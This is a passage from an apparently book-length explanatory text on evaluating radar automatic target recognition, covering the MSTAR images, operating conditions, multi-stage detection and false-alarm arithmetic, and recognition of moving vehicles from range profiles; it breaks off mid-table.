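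The 2S1 howitzer is a clear example of this similarity. Its training set has 299 images. If their directions are evenly spaced, they are 1.2 degrees apart, so every test image was taken within about 0.6 degrees of the direction of a training image of the same howitzer. The only other difference in viewpoint is that the radar looks down slightly less steeply in the test images.

That difference of two degrees has little effect on the shape of a vehicle in the image. Layover shifts a raised point toward the radar by its height times the tangent of the depression angle, and the point's shadow has a length equal to its height divided by the same tangent. For a point two meters above the ground, such as the top of a turret, this gives:

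| Depression angle | Shift toward the radar | Length of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.54 m | 7.5 m |
| 17° | 0.61 m | 6.5 m |
| 30° | 1.15 m | 3.5 m |
| 45° | 2.00 m | 2.0 m |

When the radar's depression angle changes from 17 to 15 degrees, the top of the turret shifts by about 8 centimeters, a quarter of a resolution cell. From 17 to 30 degrees, it shifts by more than half a meter, or nearly two cells, and the shadow shrinks by almost half. So a template made at 17 degrees should still line up at 15 degrees, but much of it will be out of place at 30.

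The pattern of bright and dark pixels changes a little in the standard experiment. Suppose two reflectors on a tank are 30 centimeters apart, one behind the other at the same height. Going from 17 to 15 degrees changes the difference in their round-trip distances by about 6 millimeters, a fifth of the radar's wavelength, so their echoes reinforce or cancel each other much as before. If one reflector is directly above the other, the change is about 2 centimeters, nearly two-thirds of a wavelength, and a bright pixel may go dark.

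The choice of training vehicles also matters. Eight types have only one example, so the same vehicle is used for training and testing. These types supply 2,034 of the 3,203 test images, or 64%. For the other two types, a developer can train on all three BMP-2s and three of the T-72s, so that every test vehicle is also in the training set. If the developer instead trains on one of each and tests on all six, about a quarter of the test images show vehicles that were not in the training set.

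Even in the harder version, the average score can overstate how well a recognizer handles new vehicles. A recognizer that was right every time on familiar vehicles and 80% of the time on new ones would score about 95% overall. Judging its performance on new vehicles requires separate scores for the unseen BMP-2s and T-72s.

The standard experiment is useful because a recognizer that fails it has a basic fault, and because developers can compare their methods on the same images. But it resembles what Dudgeon considered the solvable end of the problem, in which the target's signature is known and the background is uniform. He warned that running recognizers over large data sets may give little insight into situations the data don't include.

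### Accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility

The government evaluators who worked on MSTAR needed more precise terms than "works" and "doesn't work". One overall percentage would hide, for example, that a recognizer could cope with a moved turret but not with a partly hidden tank.

An early attempt came from Wright Laboratory, which managed the program for ARPA. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, divided everything that affects a radar image into three groups:

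- **Class factors** are what the recognizer is trying to find out, such as the type of vehicle and the direction it faces.
- **Known factors** influence the image, but the recognizer has their values from the start. The depression angle is one, because the aircraft can report it.
- **Noise factors** are unknown, and the recognizer doesn't try to work them out. Examples are a dent, a slightly moved part or random noise in the receiver.

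A good feature should change a lot with a class factor, predictably with a known factor, and hardly at all with a noise factor. Apparent hull length, for example, differs between a tank and a truck, changes predictably with viewing angle, and is unaffected by a dented fender. The brightness of a single pixel may depend on the dent as much as on the type of vehicle.

The groups also help explain why the same change can make one recognizer fail and not another. Software designed to treat the turret's position as a class factor will search for it, while software designed to treat it as noise has to tolerate the variation and may fail when the turret is fully reversed.

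In *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) proposed four measures of performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. They wanted evaluators to consider explicitly how the test data were related to the training data and to the conditions covered by the recognizer's models.

**Accuracy** is performance under conditions like those in training. An evaluator might train a recognizer on radar images of a T-72 taken at a 17-degree depression angle, then test it on images of the same tank taken at 15 degrees. A low score on this kind of test means something basic is wrong.

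**Extensibility** is performance under conditions that the models cover but the training images don't. Suppose MSTAR's developers tune their software only on tanks with the turret facing forward, but its geometric model of the T-72 has a turret that can rotate. Testing the software on tanks with the turret turned shows whether the model is good enough to replace the missing images. Replacing images with models was the main promise of the model-based approach, so the program needed to test it.

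**Robustness** is how well a recognizer performs under changes its designers haven't represented at all. If the model has no reactive armor (explosive blocks bolted to the outside of a tank), testing on a T-72 that carries it measures robustness. If the designers added the blocks to the model, the same images would test extensibility.

**Utility** is how well the recognizer serves its users under the conditions they face. Suppose a recognizer names 95% of tanks correctly when the turret faces forward and 60% when it is turned. In a test where one tank in ten has a turned turret, it scores 91.5%. On a battlefield where seven in ten have turned turrets, the same software scores 70.5%.

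Utility is the hardest to measure because it depends on what an enemy will do. A laboratory can report the 95% and 60% figures separately and let the user estimate how often each condition will occur. This is more helpful than one average, but it requires enough images of each condition to calculate both figures.

The same 1997 paper grouped efficiency, scalability and "synthetic trainability" under cost. Scalability matters because a recognizer that needs little computation for ten vehicle types may be slow or misidentify vehicles when there are 50. Synthetic trainability is the extent to which simulated images can replace measured ones in training.

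In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) reviewed three years of independent evaluations of the program. They described how the evaluators chose test conditions and measures, and they considered independence a critical part of the work. The evaluators were independent of the contractors who wrote the software but not of the sponsor, since they belonged to the laboratory that managed the program. According to the 1995 report, the contractors were also expected to do much of the early feature analysis, and the evaluators might only make spot checks, fill gaps and settle conflicting results.

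### Testing beyond the training conditions

MSTAR's extended operating conditions were meant to reflect real battlefields. Keydel and colleagues listed changes to the vehicle, the depression angle and the squint angle, which is how far forward or backward the radar looks from straight out to the side of its flight path. In 1998 Mossing and Ross published an evaluation of how much these conditions affected recognizer performance.

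Outside researchers could reproduce only part of such an evaluation. The public images cover the conditions as follows:

| Condition | What the public images contain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper viewing angle | Four vehicles, plus Slicy, at 30° and 45° | Nothing between 17° and 30° except Slicy at 29° |
| Squint angle | No listed variation | Can't be tested directly |
| Another vehicle of the same type | BMP-2s and T-72s | One vehicle for every other type |
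| Different version or equipment | T-72s, some with fuel drums and one with reactive armor | Most versions come from the second site |
| Moved parts | 743 images of three vehicles | Only at 30° and 45° |
| Partial hiding | No listed variation | Researchers have to simulate it |

The test of moved parts covers the turret and hatches of a T-72; the turret, guns and radar dish of a ZSU-23-4; and the firing rack and sight port of a BRDM-2. If a recognizer trained on the T-72 at 17 degrees scores lower on the 133 images of the altered tank at 30 degrees, the cause may be the turret or the steeper angle. A better test would train on the 288 images of the unaltered tank at 30 degrees, which keeps the angle the same. Those images come from a different scene at the site, though, so the ground around the tank still changes.

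The T-72 versions have a similar problem. Wise and colleagues assumed that the change of collection wasn't a significant operating condition. They may be right, but training on a 1995 tank from Alabama and testing on a 1996 version from Florida changes the tank, the site and the year, so a loss of accuracy can't be attributed to the tank alone without a further test. The cleanest comparison is among the 1996 tanks, all imaged at Eglin.

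Researchers used these images less than they might have. Of the roughly 150 publications on AFRL's list, only ten have titles that mention extended operating conditions, vehicle variants, moved parts or partly hidden vehicles. Bir Bhanu, who had surveyed the field in 1986, co-wrote eight of the ten. Titles are a rough guide, since a paper on a new classifier may include such a test without saying so in its title. But they suggest that testing under changed conditions was a specialty within the field rather than routine practice.

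In 1997 Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported earlier experiments in which they had trained a classifier on some variants of a vehicle and tested it on others. Recognition was hard for certain types of vehicle because the variants' signatures differed significantly. Lincoln Laboratory's SAIP classifier had similar trouble with the T-72 that carried fuel drums, rejecting about 15% of that tank's images.

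Worrell and colleagues got better results with "mixture templates", which combined images of several variants. To see why this can work, suppose the images of two variants of a tank have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A recognizer that requires at least 0.7, as Lincoln's 1993 classifier did, would reject one variant if it had only the other's template. If the template is the average of the two images, each variant has a correlation of 0.89 with it. A third variant that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the first two reaches 0.67, just below the threshold.

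The mixture can also match other tanks better. If a different tank has a correlation of 0.5 with each variant, its correlation with the mixture is 0.56. Blurring the details that separate one T-72 from another may also blur some that separate a T-72 from a T-62.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center avoided mixing in the effects of different sites and flights by using a radar on a tower to image a vehicle on a turntable. This technique, inverse synthetic aperture radar, builds an image from the rotation of the target instead of the movement of an aircraft. In *ATR Perfomance at Extended Operating Conditions for highly resolved ISAR-images* (2004), Kempf, Peichl and colleagues studied how well recognition withstood small changes in the position of a vehicle's parts and in the angle from which the radar looked down.

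An experimenter can image a vehicle on a turntable, open one hatch and image it again from exactly the same directions, which is almost impossible with a radar on an aircraft. Turntable tests leave out woods, mud and other vehicles, so they are better for finding out why a score falls than for predicting a score in combat. Kempf and colleagues built their templates from only the most robust reflectors in each image. This discards information that might separate similar vehicles, but a template of a few dependable points is less affected when something small on the vehicle moves.

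### Why a turned turret can be worse than a hidden one

In 1999 Ross and three colleagues titled a paper "SAR ATR - So What's The Problem?" Much of the problem is that each change from the training conditions alters the pixels that a recognizer compares.

Take the correlation score again, and suppose that an unaltered T-72 matches its template at 0.90, because speckle already spoils part of the match. Now suppose that some part of the tank, such as the turret, accounts for 30% of the echo energy (the sum of the squared pixel values). Three simple changes have quite different effects:

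| Change to the tank | Correlation with the original template |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| New equipment adds 30% to the echo energy | 0.79 |
| Something hides the 30% part completely | 0.75 |
| The 30% part moves to other pixels | 0.63 |

These results are for an idealized case, in which the hidden part leaves dark pixels, and the new equipment and the moved part appear where the template is dark. Real changes are more complicated. For example, a tree that hides a turret adds its own echoes. In the idealized case, a recognizer with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the tank with new equipment and the tank with a hidden part, but reject the one whose turret had turned.

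Moving a part, such as a turret, hurts a template match more than hiding it, because moving it creates two mismatches. The image lacks bright pixels where the template has them, and it has bright pixels where the template has none.

When a turret turns by five degrees, a corner one meter from its axis moves about 9 centimeters, well within a resolution cell. At 30 degrees the corner moves about half a meter, but the gun's muzzle, perhaps five meters from the axis, moves nearly that far after only five degrees. An open hatch usually changes a few pixels, although a flat cover can produce a bright flash if it faces the radar. The flash from a plate one meter across disappears when the plate tilts by about 0.9 degrees, so it can be strong in one image and absent from the next.

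A large change in depression angle shifts the parts of a tank by different amounts in the radar image. Going from 17 to 30 degrees moves the top of the turret more than half a meter relative to the tracks, and a toolbox halfway up about a quarter of a meter. The recognizer can slide its template to correct for a shift of the entire image, but no single position lines up with all the parts. Some corners also disappear behind other parts, and roof fittings that were hidden come into view.

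Squint has a similar effect in a different direction. At a depression angle of 15 degrees and a squint of 45 degrees, a point two meters above the ground appears about half a meter to one side of its position in an ordinary side-looking image, while the tracks stay in place.

The information available to a recognizer can matter as much as the geometry. The aircraft's instruments give the depression and squint angles, so a recognizer can allow for them before it examines the image, provided someone has flown or modeled those angles. No instrument measures the position of an enemy vehicle's turret or detects whether the crew has hung fuel drums on the back. The recognizer has to infer these from the same pixels it uses to identify the vehicle, and the more configurations it allows for, the more likely it is that some configuration of the wrong vehicle will fit.

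Dudgeon called measuring, storing and modeling all these variations in combination "an onerous task indeed". The idealized example also illustrates Higdon's objection to changing one condition at a time. A tank with 30% of its echo hidden scores 0.75 and still passes the threshold, as does a tank with 30% added, which scores 0.79. A tank with both changes, perhaps parked behind a wall with fuel drums on its visible end, scores 0.63 and fails.

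## Why does accuracy on cropped images say little about finding targets in a scene?

Accuracy on MSTAR chips measures how well a classifier names vehicles that have already been located. Each chip holds one vehicle near the middle with little around it, and in the usual experiment that vehicle is always on the target list. A recognizer on a reconnaissance aircraft has to find the vehicles first, and some may not be on its list. Most of what it examines is ground, trees and buildings.

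A tank seven meters long and 3.5 meters wide covers about 24.5 square meters, so one square kilometer contains roughly 40,000 non-overlapping patches of that size. A classifier that judged 99% of them correctly would raise about 400 false alarms. To raise only one, it would have to make no more than one mistake in 40,000 patches. The standard MSTAR test can't measure the false alarm rate on empty ground because none of its 3,203 cropped images shows an empty patch.

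### Lincoln Laboratory's three stages

In 1993, Novak's team at Lincoln Laboratory tested a radar recognizer on 339 targets and 5 square kilometers of clutter. The recognizer divided the work among three programs that ran in sequence: a detector, a discriminator and a classifier.

The detector looked for cells that were much brighter than their surroundings, rather like the nested rectangles of the infrared recognizers. To save time, it used a coarse version of the image with cells one meter across. For each cell it calculated:

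Score = (X − m) ÷ s

X is the brightness of the cell, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness of 80 cells in a square ring around it. The detector marked the cell as a possible target if the score was above a fixed threshold, K. A gap between the cell and the ring kept the tank's own bright cells out of the average.

On smooth grass with a mean brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a tank cell with a brightness of 20 scores 5. In scrub with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, an equally bright tank cell scores only 2. A detector with a threshold of 4 would therefore find the tank only on the grass.

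Engineers call this a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector. If the brightness of the ground follows a bell curve, K alone determines what share of ground cells will exceed the threshold, whether the ground is bright or dark. A square kilometer has a million one-meter cells, so with a perfectly measured mean and standard deviation, the number of false detections would be:

| Threshold K | False detections per square kilometer |
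|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.3 |

Clutter in fine-resolution radar images typically doesn't follow a bell curve, as Novak's team acknowledged, so the detector's false-alarm rate isn't constant. The team used the detector anyway because it still found targets effectively.

Vehicles parked close together can also hide one another from this kind of detector. In the earlier example of the tank on the grass, if a second tank of the same brightness covers 8 of the 80 cells in the ring, the mean rises to 11 and the standard deviation to 3.6, so the first tank's score drops from 5 to 2.5. This problem can't appear in a chip that contains a single vehicle.

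The detector grouped neighboring bright cells and cut out a region 120 feet (37 meters) square around each group. With its threshold set low enough to catch most targets, it produced about 30 false regions per square kilometer. Together these covered about 4% of the ground, and the slower programs could ignore the rest.

The discriminator examined each region at the full resolution of one foot. It first slid and rotated a tank-sized rectangle until the rectangle enclosed as much echo energy as possible, which gave the object's position and the direction it faced. It then calculated three features that tend to differ between vehicles and trees:

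- The standard deviation of the brightness inside the rectangle. It is usually larger for vehicles, which mix very bright points with dark areas.
- The share of the total energy that comes from the brightest 5% or so of the pixels. In a vehicle, a few metal corners supply much of the energy, while a tree's energy is more evenly spread.
- The fractal dimension, which measures whether the brightest pixels are scattered or clustered.

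To calculate the fractal dimension, the software kept the 50 brightest pixels in the region and counted how many boxes two pixels wide it needed to cover them all. The formula is:

Fractal dimension = log₂(number of bright pixels ÷ number of boxes)

If every bright pixel stands alone, the software needs 50 boxes and the dimension is 0. If the pixels form solid blocks, each box covers four of them and the dimension is 2. A tree in Stockbridge, New York, needed 41 boxes, which gives 0.29, and the roof of a house needed 21, which gives 1.25. The roof shows why a third program was necessary, since these features separate man-made objects from vegetation more reliably than they separate a tank from a house.

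The discriminator combined the three features into one number, the distance between the object and the average training target, adjusted for how much the targets varied. It rejected any object too far from that average. Its designers trained it only on targets, so it had no information about clutter.

More features did not necessarily improve the results. In *Discriminating Targets from Clutter*, in the same 1993 issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Kreithen, Halversen and Owirka tested features from several laboratories and companies. A discriminator with the best five features did significantly better than one with twelve, including those five. They explained that extra features don't reduce performance if the feature values of the training and test targets have the same statistics and follow a bell curve. But their training and test targets differed, and each new feature was another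 way a real target could differ from the training set.

Finally, the classifier compared each remaining object with templates of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer, and rejected it as clutter if no template matched well enough.

### Where the system lost its targets

Novak's team set the thresholds using 177 vehicles without camouflage, so that all 177 passed every stage. That perfect score describes the training data. The more useful test was on 162 vehicles under radar camouflage, which the team had placed in realistic positions. The team also ran the system on images from a single polarization, meaning that the radar sent and received only horizontally oriented waves. Its preferred images combined three such channels to reduce speckle. For a fair comparison, it set the false alarm rate to the same value for both kinds of image at every stage:

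| Stage completed | False alarms per square kilometer | Camouflaged targets left, three channels | Camouflaged targets left, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 30 | 82% | 65% |
| Discriminator | 3 | 75% | 57% |
| Classifier | 0.3 | 70% | 24% |

Of every 100 camouflaged vehicles in the three-channel images, the detector missed 18, the discriminator discarded 7 and the classifier rejected 5. A test on cropped images measures only the classifier, so it would have left out 25 of those 30 losses.

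Some of the remaining vehicles then received the wrong name. According to Novak's team, the classifier correctly named 85% of the camouflaged targets it accepted. The share of targets that the system both found and named correctly would then be 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%. (The team's confusion matrix fits a slightly higher figure of 64%, if the three types were equally common.)

The success rates of successive stages multiply, so several respectable rates can produce a poor result. Four stages that each succeed 90% of the time will together correctly handle 66% of the targets. If a developer replaced Lincoln's classifier with one that accepted and correctly named 95% of the vehicles it received, the complete system would still find and name only 71% of the camouflaged targets, because a quarter of them never reached the classifier.

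Multiplying a published chip score by a detection rate doesn't reliably give the accuracy of the whole system. Chip tests include vehicles that the detector would have missed, often dim or partly hidden ones that are also hard to identify. The vehicles it does detect may therefore be easier than average, in which case the product would be too low. If the detector locates them inaccurately, the product would be too high. Engineers can only measure the system's accuracy by running all the stages on whole scenes.

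The fractions of false alarms that pass each stage also multiply, which helps the designer. The discriminator and the classifier each removed about nine in ten, which cut the rate from 30 to 0.3 per square kilometer. Over 5 square kilometers, however, 0.3 is only one or two false alarms. If there were two, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 per square kilometer.

### Shifted and noisy chips

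Testers can make a chip test more realistic by degrading the chips. Moving the vehicle off center imitates a detector that has located it badly, and adding noise imitates a weaker radar or a longer range.

The size of the shift matters because template classifiers correct only small errors. The classifier in SAIP, Lincoln's later system for image analysts, tried shifts of up to 12 pixels. At the MSTAR chips' pixel spacing of 0.2 meters, that would correct an error of up to 2.4 meters. A detector that centers on a bright corner at the back of a seven-meter tank is off by 3.5 meters, so the classifier could not line up the whole vehicle unless an earlier stage corrected the position. Lincoln's sliding rectangle was meant to make that correction, but a bright shed or a second vehicle next to the tank might pull the rectangle away from the tank's center.

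NATO organized a shared test of radar classifiers, in which specialists from more than ten NATO countries and organizations ran different classifiers on the same images of ground targets. They used the same evaluation methods, which made the comparison fairer than one between separately published scores. NATO restricted the final report, *Ground Target Automatic Recognition by Radar*, by Kempf, Vignaud and colleagues (2008), and the public summary gives no accuracy figures.

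Public work on noise used the MSTAR chips. Montagnino, Carlson and Frankot (2005) degraded them by controlled amounts and measured how often two types of classifier still identified the vehicle correctly. They varied the strength of the ground echo relative to receiver noise, and they varied the multiplicative noise. Multiplicative noise grows with the brightness of the scene, so a strongly reflecting building can spread false energy over a dim vehicle nearby.

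Engineers have also run all three stages, from detector to classifier, on radar images with deliberate errors in the transmitted pulse. Performance held up when the multiplicative noise changed by 3 decibels, a factor of two. This suggests that small faults in the radar needn't ruin a recognizer, but it is little evidence of how one would perform when the scene changes from a field to a town.

*Predicting the effectiveness of SAR imagery for target detection* presents one formula that predicts a standard rating of how much a trained analyst can interpret in a radar image, and another that predicts how well software would detect targets in it. The analyst's rating depended mostly on resolution and the angle from which the radar looked down. Software detection depended mainly on resolution and the type of clutter, such as clear ground, forest or city. Adding noise to a cropped image doesn't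 reproduce the effect of a forest or a city, because the software still doesn't have to search for the target.

### What the sequestered tests found in 2005

The most informative public figures for complete radar recognizers come from tests that Dougherty reported to the Air Force in 2005. Outside evaluators ran several developers' software on 0.3-meter-resolution images withheld from the developers, and the results were consistent across developers.

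The conditions were much harder than in the standard MSTAR experiment. The images showed 12 military targets and 15 other vehicles from depression angles of 10, 15 and 25 degrees, against several backgrounds. Some vehicles were partly hidden. The targets included different individual vehicles of the same type and different versions, with doors, turrets and hatches in different positions.

| Measure | Threshold set to find most targets | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
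|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms from clutter, per square kilometer | About 1 | About 0.02 |
| Found targets that received the right name | 85% | Up to 95% |
| All targets found and correctly named | 76.5% | Up to 47.5% |
| Non-targets reported as targets | 50% | 10% |

The fourth row is the first row multiplied by the third. At the looser setting, nearly one target in four was either missing from the list or listed under the wrong name, compared with the roughly one in seven you would expect from an 85% naming score alone.

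These figures are much stronger evidence than a company's demonstration. But they are averages, and Dougherty's public account doesn't separate the loss caused by partly hidden vehicles from the loss caused by turned turrets, which an operator would want to know.

### Vehicles that aren't on the list

At the looser setting, the recognizers reported half of the non-targets as targets and labeled each as a vehicle from their training data. Among non-target vehicles about the size of a target, the figure was 90%. Dougherty pointed out that such vehicles could belong to allies, civilians or industry, and took the result as a warning against autonomous use.

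The false alarm rate per square kilometer doesn't include these errors, since it covers only clutter. To see the difference, take an area of 100 square kilometers that contains 10 targets and 200 other vehicles, and assume that the recognizer examines all of them:

| Reports | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9 | 5 |
| Clutter | 100 | 2 |
| Other vehicles | 100 | 20 |
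| Total | 209 | 27 |
| Share of reports that are real targets | 4% | 19% |

The stricter setting removes nearly all the clutter, but ordinary vehicles now make up three-quarters of the reports. At this setting, even one ordinary vehicle per 5 square kilometers would produce as many false reports as the clutter does. A recognizer tested in empty countryside could therefore meet its false alarm requirement and still be of little use near a busy road.

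Rejecting confusers is hard because the classifier also has to accept targets that look unusual. In the SAIP test, Lincoln's classifier rejected some images of a T-72 with fuel drums and accepted some of a Humvee. That test used two confusers and vehicles parked at one site. The sequestered images from 2005 also included targets with turned turrets and partly hidden targets, and a threshold loose enough to keep 90% of those targets probably let in many trucks as well.

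A simple rejection rule discards an image only when its best match is too poor. *Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition* (2003) develops two-sided tests for confusers, which can also reject a score for being too high, and tries them on public radar data. Some statistical models need this upper limit. If a model treats the echo in each pixel as a random value centered on zero, weak echoes fall near the peak of the bell curve, and a dark patch of ground can score higher than any real tank. Such a score is suspicious because a real tank would almost never fit the model that well.

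Developers can also train the classifier on examples of non-targets, which Dougherty called the surest way to reduce these errors. But no training set can cover every possible non-target, and a classifier trained on buses and bulldozers may still meet a cement mixer. Results also depend on which non-targets the evaluators choose, as the rise from 50% to 90% shows. A claim that a recognizer rejects 90% of non-targets means little unless the evaluators say whether they were pickup trucks or another country's tanks.

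### Searching thousands of square kilometers an hour

False alarms become a much bigger problem when the radar covers ground quickly. In Dougherty's example of a search at 4,000 square kilometers an hour, clutter causes a false alarm every 0.9 seconds at the looser setting and every 45 seconds at the stricter one.

These rates are for images at 0.3-meter resolution. To cover the most ground, the Global Hawk drone used 1-meter resolution, which makes it harder to tell a vehicle from a bush. Dougherty's panel found that at this resolution, software working from a single pass raised up to 100 times too many false alarms to screen the images from one Global Hawk at its maximum coverage rate. An analyst would not have time to check them all.

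Global Hawk's planned coverage was 140,000 square kilometers a day, or about 5,800 an hour. Assuming an analyst needed 30 seconds to check each report, one analyst could check 120 an hour and keep up only if the software raised no more than about 0.02 false alarms per square kilometer. At 100 times that rate, the software would send nearly 12,000 reports an hour, enough to occupy about 100 analysts. Even a very fast analyst couldn't keep up with that. Commanders asked Global Hawk for only a small fraction of the imagery it could collect, because nobody could study the rest.

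Another option is to send a second aircraft to check each report. Dougherty's panel worked out how fast it would have to fly. Let C be the area searched per hour and f the number of false alarms per square kilometer. The search then produces C × f false alarms an hour. Each has an average area of 1/f square kilometers to itself, so the panel took the distance between neighbors to be 1/√f kilometers. If the second aircraft can identify an object from r kilometers away, it can leave one location early and stop short of the next, which saves 2r kilometers per trip:

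Speed needed = (1/√f − 2r) × C × f

If the aircraft has to fly directly over each object, r is zero and the formula becomes C × √f. To search 4,000 square kilometers an hour at the looser setting, the aircraft would have to fly at 4,000 kilometers an hour, more than three times the speed of sound. At the stricter setting, it would have to fly at about 570 kilometers an hour, which a jet can manage. A sensor that works from one kilometer away would lower that speed to about 410.

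The required speed varies with the square root of the false-alarm rate, so a hundredfold cut in false alarms reduces it only tenfold. The formula also leaves out the time spent looking, and it assumes that real targets are rare and that the second aircraft never makes a mistake.

If the second aircraft is too slow, the search has to slow down to match. An aircraft that flew at 300 kilometers an hour and had to pass over each object could support a search of about 2,100 square kilometers an hour at the stricter setting, so two could support the full 4,000. At the looser setting, one could support only 300 square kilometers an hour, and the full search would need 14.

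The panel also considered a single aircraft that stops searching whenever it checks a report. If each check takes T hours, the area it covers per hour is:

Area covered = C ÷ (1 + C × f × T)

If each false alarm took one minute to check, a radar that could search 4,000 square kilometers an hour would cover about 1,700 at the stricter setting and 59 at the looser one. To keep 90% of its full search rate, it could produce at most one false alarm per 600 square kilometers.

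These examples count only false reports caused by clutter. Also counting those caused by ordinary vehicles, in the earlier area with two per square kilometer, the stricter setting would produce 0.22 false reports per square kilometer instead of 0.02. The second aircraft would then have to fly at nearly 1,900 kilometers an hour, and the single aircraft with one-minute checks would cover about 255 square kilometers an hour.

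## Could radar identify vehicles while they were moving?

The radar recognizers described so far worked on images of parked vehicles. A moving vehicle appears smeared and shifted in such an image, so in the 1990s researchers turned to high-range-resolution (HRR) profiles, which a radar can record in a fraction of a second. In tests published up to the mid-2000s, software could often identify a vehicle after several looks if a tracker kept following the right one. But nearly all of these tests used profiles made from images of parked vehicles, so they are weaker evidence than tests on vehicles driving on a road.

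### Why a moving vehicle smears and shifts

A radar needs time to build a two-dimensional image. At a range of 30 kilometers, a radar like the one that collected the MSTAR images must gather echoes over about 1,560 meters of flight to reach a resolution of 0.3 meters. An aircraft flying at 200 meters a second takes nearly 8 seconds to cover that distance.

The software works out where an object lies along the flight path from the Doppler shift, which is the change in an echo's frequency caused by relative motion. Objects ahead of the aircraft are getting closer and return a slightly higher frequency, while objects behind it return a lower one. A truck driving toward the radar also raises the frequency, so the software puts it in the wrong place:

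Displacement = range × truck's speed toward the radar ÷ aircraft's speed

A truck 30 kilometers away that approaches at 5 meters a second appears 750 meters from its true position, so it may appear to be in a field or a lake.

The truck also gets 39 meters closer during those 8 seconds, so its echoes spread over about 130 range cells. Software could correct this if it knew how the truck had moved. But an 8-millimeter error in the distance shifts an echo by half a wavelength, and nobody can predict a truck's path on a dirt road that precisely. Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2002), in *Classification and Tracking of Moving Ground Vehicles*, concluded that unknown motion prevented radars from reliably forming two-dimensional images of moving vehicles.

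### What a short burst of pulses can measure

A profile needs only a brief burst of pulses. If the burst lasts 20 milliseconds, a tank approaching at 5 meters a second moves only 10 centimeters, and the radar can correct for that because it measures the tank's approach speed. As in an image, the profile's resolution along the line of sight is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 500 megahertz gives 0.3 meters, so a seven-meter tank seen from the front covers about 23 range cells.

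The same burst lets the software separate the tank from the ground by sorting the echoes by Doppler shift, which is twice the speed toward the radar divided by the wavelength. For the tank this is about 320 hertz. The ground has a Doppler shift too, because the aircraft is moving. If the radar looks out to the side with a beam one degree wide, the ground at the edges of the beam approaches or recedes at up to 1.7 meters a second. The tank approaches faster than that, so its echoes fall outside the ground's band of frequencies. *1D HRR data analysis and ATR assessment* (Williams, Gross and colleagues, 1998) gave this separation as one reason that HRR radar suits moving vehicles.

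Only a vehicle's motion toward or away from the radar helps separate its echoes from those of the ground. A vehicle driving at 10 meters a second within 10 degrees of straight across the radar's view approaches or recedes at no more than about 1.7 meters a second, so its echoes mix with the ground's.

### How a small turn changes the profile

Suppose a seven-meter vehicle is side-on to the radar, with a strong reflector at each end. Both reflectors are the same distance from the radar, so their echoes fall in the same range cell. If the vehicle turns by 2.5 degrees, one reflector ends up 0.3 meters farther from the radar than the other (7 × sin 2.5°), and their echoes fall in different cells.

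A much smaller turn changes how the echoes add within the cell. After a turn of 0.064 degrees, the round trip to one reflector is half a wavelength longer than the trip to the other, so echoes that reinforced each other now cancel. At about 0.13 degrees they reinforce each other again, so a turn of 0.12 degrees is enough to take a peak in the profile from bright to dark and almost back.

Seen from the front, the vehicle is about 3.5 meters across, and the full cycle takes about 0.26 degrees. Published estimates are similar. Levin and Kay (2000) wrote in *Optimum tracking and target identification using GMTI and HRR profiles* that the profiles of typical ground vehicles stop resembling one another after a change of more than 0.1 degrees. Ressler, Williams and colleagues used about 0.3 degrees in *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*.

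Storing a separate profile for every 0.13 degrees would take about 2,800 profiles per vehicle at a single depression angle. Developers instead averaged the profiles within each slice of half a degree or one degree, much as Lincoln Laboratory had averaged images to make its templates.

### Matching a profile to a library

The Air Force's main program for recognizing vehicles from profiles was SHARP, the Systems-Oriented High Range Resolution Automatic Recognition Program. Sullivan, Ressler and Williams describe its matching method in *Signature-aided tracking using HRR profiles*. The software lines up the centers of the measured profile and a stored template, pairs the values in matching cells, and fits a straight line through the pairs. The score is the sum of the squared distances from the line. Fitting a line removes differences in overall strength, so a profile exactly twice as strong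 as the template still matches perfectly. The software repeats the comparison with the template shifted by up to five cells in each direction and keeps the lowest score.

Suppose a tank's measured profile has the values 2, 8, 4 and 2. A tank template with the values 1, 4, 2 and 1 fits it perfectly and scores 0, while a truck template with the values 1, 2, 4 and 1 scores about 21. If the software shifts the truck template one cell to the left, to read 2, 4, 1 and 0, its score falls to about 7.5. Shifting corrects small position errors, as it did in Lincoln's image classifier, but it can also make the wrong template fit better.

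SHARP compared each profile with templates within about five degrees of the vehicle's estimated direction. It used half-degree templates and tried each at 11 positions, making about 220 comparisons for each type of vehicle.

A profile also contains much less information than an image. A tank covers about 270 cells in a radar image of 0.3-meter resolution but only about 23 in a profile taken from the front, because each cell in the profile adds up everything at the same distance. A peak could come from a hatch on the left of the tank or a bracket on the right. With fewer details to compare, it is harder to reject unlisted vehicles, which was already difficult with full images.

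Sullivan and colleagues found several examples of this ambiguity:

- A T-72's profile from one side of its nose resembled its profile from the same angle on the other side.
- One strong reflector dominated the profile of an M35 truck over a wide range of angles at the front, which hid the rest of the truck's structure.
- Near broadside, where the radar sees a vehicle from the side, the profiles of different vehicles tended to collapse into a single lump, and the truck matched the T-72 fairly well.

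They responded to the broadside problem by ignoring the profiles there and relying on the vehicle's position and speed.

### Where the test profiles came from

Ordinary moving-target radars could show that vehicles were on a road but couldn't identify them individually. Johnson and Grayson (1998), in *Moving target exploitation*, describe a DARPA program of the same name that aimed to track thousands of vehicles automatically and classify them from profiles and, where possible, two-dimensional images of moving targets.

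The Air Force was working on the same problem. In *Automatic target recognition of time critical moving targets*, Williams, Westerkamp and colleagues (2000) studied how well software could tell vehicles apart by range profiles alone. They had no statistically significant set of measurements of moving vehicles, so they used MSTAR's images of parked ones and called this an "interim step". Ressler and colleagues gave the same reason for using the MSTAR images.

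Each possible source of profiles leaves something out:

| Source | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
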